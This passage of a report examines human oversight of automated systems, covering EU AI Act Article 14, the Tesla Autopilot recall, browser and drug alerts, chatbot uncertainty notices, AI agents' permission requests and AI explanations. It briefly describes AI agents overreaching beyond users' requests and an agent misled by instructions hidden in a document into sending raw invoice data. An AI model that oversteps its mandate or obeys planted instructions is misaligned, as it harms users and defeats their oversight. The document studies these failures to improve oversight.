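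The Article is concerned in particular with risks that persist after the maker has met the Act's other requirements, so it does not treat oversight as a substitute for a good system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, data governance, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The order is similar to ISO 14971's. However, the maker may either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation that uses it to carry out, so a hospital could end up with a procedure where a better screen was possible.

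Paragraph 4 lists five things that the maker has to enable the overseer to do. Each can become a task in a usability test.

| Clause | Duty | Possible test on the sepsis screen |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A data feed freezes and every estimate stays the same for two hours. Does the nurse report it, and how soon? |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | After a long run of right flags, a wrong one appears. Does the nurse examine the patient before accepting it? |
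| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | One patient has a low estimate, another an estimate based on old readings, and a third none. Does the nurse choose the right next step for each? |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A doctor has begun treatment because of a false flag. Does the nurse override the flag and ask the doctor to review the treatment? |
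| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | A fault puts a flag beside every patient. Can the nurse stop the system, and does the ward return to manual checks? |

Clause (b) is the easiest to satisfy on paper, because a nurse who can define automation bias is aware of it in the ordinary sense, and a maker could teach the definition with a training slide. But training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from flawed advice. The test in the table is more demanding than the clause's wording because it measures what the nurse does. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* says that the Article neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses the difficulty of supervising accurate systems. The first criticism is too strong, since the current text names automation bias, but the second is fair.

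Meeting clauses (d) and (e) takes more than a working button. The nurse may know how to reject a flag and still hesitate to contradict a doctor who has acted on it. Stopping the system is safe only if the ward has enough staff to check patients by hand.

Article 14 does not specify a test, a number of participants or a pass mark. The maker has to enable people to oversee the system "as appropriate and proportionate", and on a narrow reading, a nurse who can find the "Reject" button can oversee it, even if she almost never uses the button on a wrong flag. The Article also does not require anyone to compare nurses who use the screen with nurses who don't, or to check whether their skill fades. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting standards that makers could use to show that they comply with the Act. A standard could fill these gaps if it set a test method and a minimum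 result, but not if it specified only what controls the screen must have.

The Article's one numerical rule is that at least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25. But that figure could be close to one in five if both tend to trust the machine on the same faces, so a test should measure how often both checkers wrongly confirm the same match.

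The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had amended the Act by late July 2026. Makers can find the date for their product in the amended Article 113, which sets when each part of the Act applies.

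### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot is a widely used product that depends on human supervision. It steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. The car monitors whether the driver seems engaged and warns them if not.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 211 of them in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

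| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of the crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. In 82% of the 135 incidents with braking and steering data, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement, but NHTSA concluded that the warnings had not kept their attention on driving.

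The crash data are strong evidence that the monitoring could fail to detect that a driver was not watching. They do not show how often drivers supervise successfully, because they exclude drivers who braked in time.

NHTSA also found fault with the design of Autopilot, which resisted the driver's attempts to steer and switched off its own steering if the driver persisted. This could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Competitors' systems paused their steering and then resumed it. In another 111 crashes, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the speed control stayed on. Overriding the system without knowing it is a use error, and a louder warning to watch the road would not address its cause.

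Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023, covering about two million vehicles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out the five parts of the remedy, which Tesla delivered as a software update:

- Drivers could choose a setting in which one pull of the stalk turned on Autopilot, and steering by hand would then switch off both the steering and the speed control.
- The car applied stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and similar controls away from highways.
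- It monitored drivers more closely just after they turned on Autopilot.
- It suspended Autopilot for a week after repeated inattention.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, it showed attention warnings in larger text and higher on the screen.

Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* describes the update as additional controls and alerts to encourage drivers to keep supervising. Supporters of the fourth view would notice that the update still let drivers use Autopilot off the highway. That was one of the listed problems, and Tesla responded by checking drivers' attention more strictly. Safety advocates had long been concerned that Autopilot was not designed for roads other than limited-access highways (Associated Press, 2024). Making it unavailable on other roads would have been a control of the first rank. The week-long suspension is stronger than a message, but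 it takes effect only after a driver has repeatedly failed to pay attention.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars, preliminary tests, and the fact that part of the remedy was optional and easy to reverse. Nine of the crashes were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of control on slippery roads, and five involved an accidental override of the steering. When NHTSA's testers obscured the camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update. They also found that a driver could change the single-pull setting while driving.

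Twenty crashes do not prove that the remedy failed. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in roughly the last year of its earlier review, or about 18 a month, so 20 in four and a half months could even be an improvement. But the new count was preliminary and covered only cars that already had the update, and a fair comparison needs crashes per mile. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the distance driven each week with Autopilot on, with and without the remedy. It also asked how Tesla had validated parts of the remedy, including any evaluations with human participants, and whether the company had predicted the percentage of crashes those parts would prevent.

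A usability study should answer those questions before a product's release, but NHTSA had to ask them after two million cars were due to receive the change. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) had the update by January 2026. That figure does not measure the update's effectiveness. CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software*, about a separate inquiry that began in October 2025, still listed Autopilot among the systems under investigation. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the remedy works.

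In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) also began an engineering analysis of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that still needs an attentive driver. The analysis examines whether the system detects that poor visibility has degraded its performance and alerts the driver in time to respond. The sepsis banner similarly depends on software that can detect poor data and warn users in time. If the software misses the problem or detects it too late, the wording of the message hardly matters.

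### Replies to the fourth view

Some hazards have no design solution. Sepsis can look like other illnesses, so no model can catch every case without ever raising a false flag. The maker could withdraw the model, but some patients it would have flagged might then die because nobody noticed their sepsis. FDA allows for such cases, saying that users should at least receive enough information to understand and avoid the hazard if no better option exists. The fourth view is therefore most useful as a demand that makers try stronger controls first, and is much less plausible as a ban on relying on people.

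Removing the human also removes that person's chance to catch the machine's mistakes. Waymo's driverless cars sometimes passed stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing or whose stop arms were out. Waymo fixed the software in all affected cars by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall the next month. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the software was fixed. The fix was a design change that did not depend on anyone reading a warning, but it still needed evidence that it worked, as the Autopilot alerts did.

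A third reply is to test Green's first step as a hypothesis. In the experiments on wrong medical advice, some groups resisted the advice far better than others, so "people can't do it" is not a general law. A maker who finds that nurses reject 95% of dangerous flags has evidence that can't be dismissed just by citing Green's general argument. Bainbridge's argument is harder to answer this way, because she was concerned with what happens to attention and skill after months in which almost nothing goes wrong.

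### A result that would change their minds

A supporter of the fourth view could accept the banner as a control if the maker first showed that stronger controls were impractical or already in place. If a cheap clip would hold a loose sensor cable, the maker should fit the clip even if the banner works 99% of the time.

The maker would then need results from ordinary shifts at least several months after installation, when missing readings had become rare. The nurses should not know which event is a test, and some of them should have trained with the screen from the start, because these are the successors Bainbridge worried about. For a hazard with a 5% limit on failures, a group of hospitals could supply the 59 nurses that the second view's calculation requires. Most makers would still be unable to recruit enough nurses for a 1% limit.

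For Autopilot, the persuasive result would be a clear drop in the rate per mile of crashes in which the driver had at least five seconds to see the hazard. Even then, it would be hard to attribute the drop to the new alerts, because Tesla also released updates outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, and nearly every car now has the recall remedy, which leaves few for comparison. Tesla could have made the alerts' effect measurable by introducing them in a random selection of cars a few months before the rest.

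## Do users who understand a warning act on it?

Autopilot's attention warnings are easy to understand and would probably have passed a comprehension test with an 85% pass mark, but NHTSA concluded that they had not kept drivers' attention on driving. The second view's tests of symbols and labels support a claim of safety only if people who understand a message usually act on it. Researchers have checked this for browser warnings, drug alerts, chatbot notices and the permission requests of AI agents.

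### A browser warning that few people understood

When a browser cannot confirm that a connection leads to the real website, it stops and shows a warning. Someone on the network may be trying to read the user's data, or the website's owner may have set up the site badly. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues described a new version of this warning for Google's Chrome browser in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They measured separately whether people understood the warning and whether they obeyed it.

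To measure comprehension, the researchers collected 7,537 answers to one-question surveys. Each respondent saw the text of one of five warnings, all in the same plain layout. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let malware onto the computer or let a hacker read the email. The correct answer, that a hacker might read the email, was chosen by 49.2% of respondents who saw the new text and 37.7% of those who saw Chrome's old text. Guessing would have scored 50%. Another question asked what a hacker might see if the user ignored the warning on a bank's website. Among respondents who saw the new text, 18% chose bank statements and 65% chose "All of the above". Respondents did better at judging false alarms. Whichever text they saw, they rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site.

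The researchers then showed four versions of the warning to users of pre-release Chrome for a month and counted how often people turned back.

| Text | Design | Warnings obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The old warning design gave the safe and unsafe choices equal prominence. The new one had a bright blue button for turning back and hid the link to the website behind the word "Advanced". After Google released the grey version of the new design, the share of warnings that users obeyed rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% several months later.

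The second and third versions have the same text, so a test of the wording would give them the same score. Users obeyed one of them 26 points more often than the other. The new text did improve understanding of the threat by 11.5 points, but it raised obedience by only 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 3.2 if every decision was independent. (The button for continuing was slightly larger with the new text, which could have hidden a small effect.)

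A maker who relied on comprehension scores would have rejected all four versions, including the one that kept far more people away from a possible attack. The same maker could accept a message that scores 95% for comprehension but has no effect on what people do.

Felt and colleagues still considered comprehension the more important goal. They could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, so some of the people who turned back had avoided a harmless website. On the sepsis screen, following a false alert would matter little for the yellow banner but more for the red flag, and a nurse cannot tell from a button's colour which flags are wrong.

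### Drug alerts and the meaning of a 90% dismissal rate

When a doctor orders a drug that could interact with another one the patient takes, the hospital's software may interrupt with an alert. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites dismissal rates from 49% to 96% for these alerts, with a median of 87%. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* puts the rate at up to 90% and attributes the dismissals to low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases. Clinical papers call these events overrides, although many are only dismissals.

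The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many alerts, most of them unimportant, that they stop paying attention to each one. This is partly a reasonable response to irrelevant alerts and partly habituation, where the doctor closes the alert automatically before reading it. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alerts can create this habit, and clinicians then miss true alerts as well. Removing false alerts gives doctors who still read alerts a reason to trust the rest, but doctors who no longer read them may need an alert that looks different or cannot be closed with the usual click.

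A high dismissal rate does not show that either process has done harm. One hospital in the 2025 review averaged 48 alerts per admission and later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four that mattered. Suppose its doctors dismissed 42 of the 48, close to the median rate. They could have reached that rate by dismissing only insignificant alerts and acting on all four important ones, or by dismissing alerts at random and missing three or four of the important ones.

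Some alerts result from software faults, and users are right to dismiss them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that tells doctors to verify a patient's home medicines. It appears if the doctor opens the record before the pharmacist has finished verifying them.

In other cases, the clinician closes the alert but intends to do something useful. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients, which appeared 1,243 times. Clinicians overrode it 742 times (59.6%). In 283 of those cases they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", which may well have been the right next step. In another 188 they said they would review the patient's chart. These reasons show only what clinicians said they would do, and they may have picked whichever was quickest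 to click. A study would need to check whether anyone took the measurement.

Differences in override rates between patients can also suggest whether clinicians are thinking about an alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined an alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of anti-inflammatory painkillers. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). Calculated from the paper's counts, the rate was 60% for patients who had already taken such a drug and 4% for those who had not. Prescribers also overrode the alert less often for patients with the more severe form of the genetic condition (30%) than for those with the milder form (39%). The annual rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024 and lower in between, so there is no sign that prescribers grew steadily more careless.

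Those figures suggest that prescribers considered the patient rather than closing the alert out of habit. They don't prove that the decisions were right, since a drug that caused no trouble last year may cause some this year. To find out whether they were, experts would have to review the records without knowing what the prescriber did and judge which alerts mattered. The useful figures are the dismissal rates for those alerts and for the rest.

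### Chatbot notices and uncertain answers

Many chatbots display a standing notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The notice is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so users can't tell from it which answers to doubt. It can make people more cautious about everything or prompt them to check an answer elsewhere. A particular answer can also include an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but".

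Suppose that 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong. A standing notice that makes users reject an extra tenth of all answers prevents two cases of over-reliance and causes eight of under-reliance. If the chatbot instead expresses doubt in 16 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, and users reject half of the doubtful answers, they reject eight wrong answers and five right ones. The second design works better only because the doubt appears mostly in wrong answers. If the chatbot expressed doubt equally often in right and wrong answers, users would reject both at the same rate, as they do with the notice.

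Much of this work began with *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions with help from a language model that sometimes expressed uncertainty. These expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance and made participants' answers more accurate, particularly when the model used the first person. Any accuracy lost by rejecting the model's right answers was therefore smaller than the accuracy gained by rejecting its wrong ones.

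Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three measures: adding a disclaimer about relying on the model, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer, and leaving the answer's conclusion implicit. Their 400 participants answered each question alone, then again after seeing the model's advice. The measures reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which suggests that people also rejected more correct advice. A maker who measured only over-reliance could have reported that the measures worked.

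More detailed information about an AI's uncertainty is not necessarily better for users. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on a model appropriately and others do not. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested three levels of detail in a large experiment. Marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them detect its errors. Perhaps the unmarked words looked more trustworthy by comparison.

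When uncertainty was marked on the relations an answer states, such as a link between a drug and a symptom, participants instead clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They also reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information. They did not agree with the AI more often, so a study that recorded only final answers would have missed the change. Participants seem to have used the marks as a substitute for checking. Both these marks and a single uncertainty level for the whole answer lowered participants' confidence in their own final answers.

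These results give little support for listing a "notice under the chat window" as a control in a risk file. They support uncertainty wording more strongly, provided the maker has shown that the wording appears more often when the model is wrong and that users check answers more when they see it.

### Permission requests from AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer, such as editing files, running commands or sending email. Many agents stop before a risky step and show an alert so the user can allow or deny the step. A coding agent can show hundreds of these alerts in a session.

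Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. This figure has the same weakness as the dismissal rates in hospitals, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The company therefore also reported an experiment with a planted error, in which it paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

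The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This looks like habituation, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have approved commands quickly from the start. Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers working on their own projects may be more careful. They would still have to refuse dangerous commands several times as often for the requests to be a reliable control.

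Users' own accounts suggest that many don't read the requests fully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle them. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Carelessness may be more common than these answers suggest, since few people like to admit to it.

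However, three-quarters of the practitioners said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. Some of them may have moved their attention from single requests to the work as a whole.

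Records of people reviewing agents' finished code are similarly ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, it would have been sensible to approve more and comment less.

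*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people did not make better decisions when they received fewer approval requests, which suggests that the number of requests alone does not explain careless approval. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model approved eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

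| How permission worked | Average requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Participant decides every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Model decides some actions | 10 | 53.9% |
| Participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The group that was asked for approval most often blocked the most overreaching actions. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. Every group had the same plain-language descriptions, so poor information does not explain the difference between groups. Setting a rule may have left people feeling that they had already dealt with the risk. Not every approval was a mistake. Nearly everyone allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which counted as overreach only because nobody had requested it. Allowing the agent to read private messages is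 harder to excuse, but 17 of the 23 people it asked in the third group did so. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, which is another reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of safety.

### When understanding does help

Many permission requests give users little information about what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most permission requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and linked 31 of them to requests that did not show what the command would do. Even a short, familiar-looking command can run a script with anything in it. In 80 of the 290 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically.

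Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better information changes decisions. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. Instructions hidden in a document mislead the agent, which copies the raw invoice data into a report and asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

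Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. Half of the requests were unsafe. The published counts can also be used to calculate d′, which measures how well people tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 1.3 |
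| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 1.5 |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 1.6 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 1.8 |

Understanding and behaviour improved together, unlike in the Chrome experiment. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Chrome always recommended turning back, and a prominent button could encourage people to do that without improving their understanding. The volunteers had to approve some requests and refuse others. A design that pushed them towards either answer would have increased one kind of error, so they needed to know what each requested action would do.

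Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The advantage of the last screen over the full log is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The volunteers typically took 33 seconds per decision with the last screen, twice as long as with the short description. At that pace, 100 requests would take 55 minutes. Few users would keep that up, so the design suits a few important decisions better than a constant stream of small ones.

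### Designs that change what people do

Blocking has the largest effect in these studies. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* compares three levels of alert in one specialist hospital. The system intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions with a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those with a warning-level alert and 1% of those with a reminder. The hospital did not assign the levels at random, and the mandatory alerts may have concerned the clearest errors, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the prescriptions. The reminders still look like a poor use of attention, because they made up 42% of the alerts but stopped so few prescriptions.

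The value of a block depends on how accurate its triggering rule is, because a false block may delay treatment, whereas a false alert that can be closed wastes only a few seconds. The sepsis screen could reasonably withhold an estimate when the blood pressure is six hours old, because taking a new reading is quick and nearly always appropriate, but it should not stop a nurse from rejecting a flag.

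Safe defaults protect people who do not stop to decide. Chrome's new design made turning back the easy choice but still let users proceed. Anthropic went further and, on 14 August 2026, began making automatic review the default for many users of its coding agent. A classifier allows most actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. In the experiment with planted commands, it blocked 89% of them. That comparison included only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the classifier would block safe ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

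A more specific alert appears only when it applies to the current patient or action. The hospital with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it with narrower criteria. Alerts fell by 75%, and clinicians accepted the new system better. For the sepsis screen, the banner could appear only when a missing reading might change the estimate enough to matter.

The evidence on timing is more indirect. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work, but only 3% of the requests it makes while working. People may find a plan easier to judge, and they have less to lose by changing it. They may also reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangers. A maker could compare a banner that is always visible with one that appears when the nurse opens the patient's estimate, and count the new readings that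 follow each.

A usability test of any of these designs has to record more than whether people can explain the message:

| What to record | On the sepsis screen | What a comprehension score would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The user's next action | Whether the nurse takes a new reading | People who understand and carry on |
| Responses when the message matters and when it does not | New readings for patients at risk and for patients with a harmless gap in the data | Caution about everything |
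| The reason for each dismissal, and what followed | The nurse says she will measure later; does she? | Justified dismissals, and good intentions that come to nothing |
| What the user checked, and for how long | Whether the nurse opens the chart or examines the patient | People who use the message as a substitute for checking |
| How many similar messages came before | Response to the first banner and to the fortieth | Habituation within a shift |
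| Attempts to avoid the message | Muting the tone, or entering an old reading as new | Controls that users have switched off or bypassed |

Most tests show a participant each warning once or twice, when it is still new and the room is quiet. If a nurse normally sees 40 banners in a shift, the maker should put the one that matters near the end of the test, after a realistic number of harmless ones.

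## Do explanations help users catch wrong outputs?

If the sepsis screen's risk file lists the panel of reasons as protection against wrong flags, nurses should reject more wrong flags with the panel than without it, while still accepting the correct ones. To do that, they have to read the panel and understand it. A study can measure reading, understanding and the decisions to accept or reject flags, but a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the next.

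| What the test measures | How to measure it on the sepsis screen | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Track nurses' eyes, or hide an instruction in the panel | Whether they understood what they read |
| Understanding | Ask nurses to predict which patients the model will flag | Whether they notice when the model is wrong |
| Catching wrong outputs | Compare decisions on right and wrong flags, with and without the panel | Which part of the panel made the difference |

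### Three experiments from 2021 to 2023

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The advice helped people, but adding explanations did not help them further. The study had more than 1,600 participants and used an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, and answered logic questions from a law school admission test, where it was right about 65% of the time. Several earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. The paper points out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

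In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think harder about an AI's advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose ingredients to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or click to request it. These designs, called cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so choosing by satisfaction score would favour the less effective designs.

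In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing problems. Some of the AI's predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. With a biased model, the map highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a clue that the model was unreliable.

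| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost when using the biased models (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that interval, clinicians would do worse than without AI.

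### People who skip the explanation

Some of those clinicians may have studied the heat maps without recognising the problem, and others may hardly have looked at them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, discovered by accident how often people skip explanations. They analysed responses from 283 online participants who predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's suggestion, and then answered again. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Depending on their group, participants saw no explanation, coloured highlighting on the student's data, a bar chart or a written text.

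To identify careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown this explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. The case was the easiest of the set, and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. A few may have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. But participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 45% of cases, which suggests that they often skipped the details.

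Most of them were still taking the task seriously. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion, and those who decided within two seconds were right at least as often as those who took more than 20. They spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first. This is reasonable, but it means an explanation gets the least attention when the user and the AI have made the same mistake. For example, a nurse who already thinks a patient is well will probably not study the reasons for a model's low estimate.

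Users who look at an explanation for longer may spend less time checking something else, so longer viewing is not necessarily better. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tracked the gaze of 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned nurses' shifts. The staff reviewed six suggested changes to a shift plan with a short reason for each, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without reasons. With reasons, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. The staff accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without.

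Planners can check a suggestion only by looking at the plan. Rollwagen and colleagues therefore suspect that the reasons replaced some of this checking and served mainly as reassurance. Part of the shift may just reflect the time it takes to read extra text. The study also counted how many suggestions planners accepted but did not record which suggestions were wrong, so planners could have accepted the same number but chosen better or worse ones. Most of those who engaged with the reasons called them useful, but this does not show whether the reasons helped them catch wrong suggestions.

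### What people wrongly infer

The panel on the sepsis screen is a feature importance explanation, which ranks the readings by how much each one affected this patient's estimate. It does not show how the estimate would change if a reading changed, or which readings matter most for other patients. A nurse who sees "high pulse" at the top might still conclude that slowing the pulse would lower the estimate.

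Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found that people often make this kind of inference. They first interviewed nine people about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. When an explanation lacked the information they wanted, the interviewees usually guessed how it worked and based their answer on that guess. Showing them other explanations did not reliably help. One person thought a second explanation confirmed their mistaken reading of the first.

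The researchers then tested 316 people online, half of them with feature importance explanations. Those who saw only the explanation and a short note correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that the explanation could answer. For the other questions, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the published scores imply that they got only about 37% of these right. Another group had first used a chatbot that told them when their question went beyond the explanation, said why, and gave them an explanation that could answer it. This group scored 80.4% on the first type of question and about 73% on the second, although they could not use the chatbot during the test. A maker could apply the same idea to the sepsis panel with a short note such as "These readings affected this estimate. Changing them may not change the patient's risk."

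People can also misread information about uncertainty. In another part of the nurse scheduling study, a shaded band around a forecast of patients' care needs was wider where the forecast was more uncertain. Many participants looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of judging its width. On a scale from 0 to 1 for picking the right days, participants averaged 0.94 when asked which days needed a change of plan, but 0.38 when asked which days had the least uncertain forecast. A note explaining the band did not prevent the mistake. One planner also said, "it's not much use to me if the program says that it's uncertain".

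### Inaccurate explanations

An explanation can also misrepresent the model. Many methods approximate a complex model with a simpler description, and users usually can't tell how close the approximation is. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured how much such errors affect understanding. They showed 200 people graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Highlighting marked that stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted the highlighting so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place.

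After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 new graphs, where guessing would have scored 50%. Those with fully correct highlighting were right 69.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% when the highlighting was 85% correct, 54.4% when it was 70% correct and 52.5% when it was 55% correct. The difference between the first two groups is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better for the 85% group. Participants whose highlighting was 70% correct did little better than guessing.

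Some of them did not notice, since 37% of participants in the 55% group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who had correct highlighting. A maker who relied on that question would greatly underestimate the problem. Even with correct highlighting, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions, and 11 of those 23 could not name the rule afterwards.

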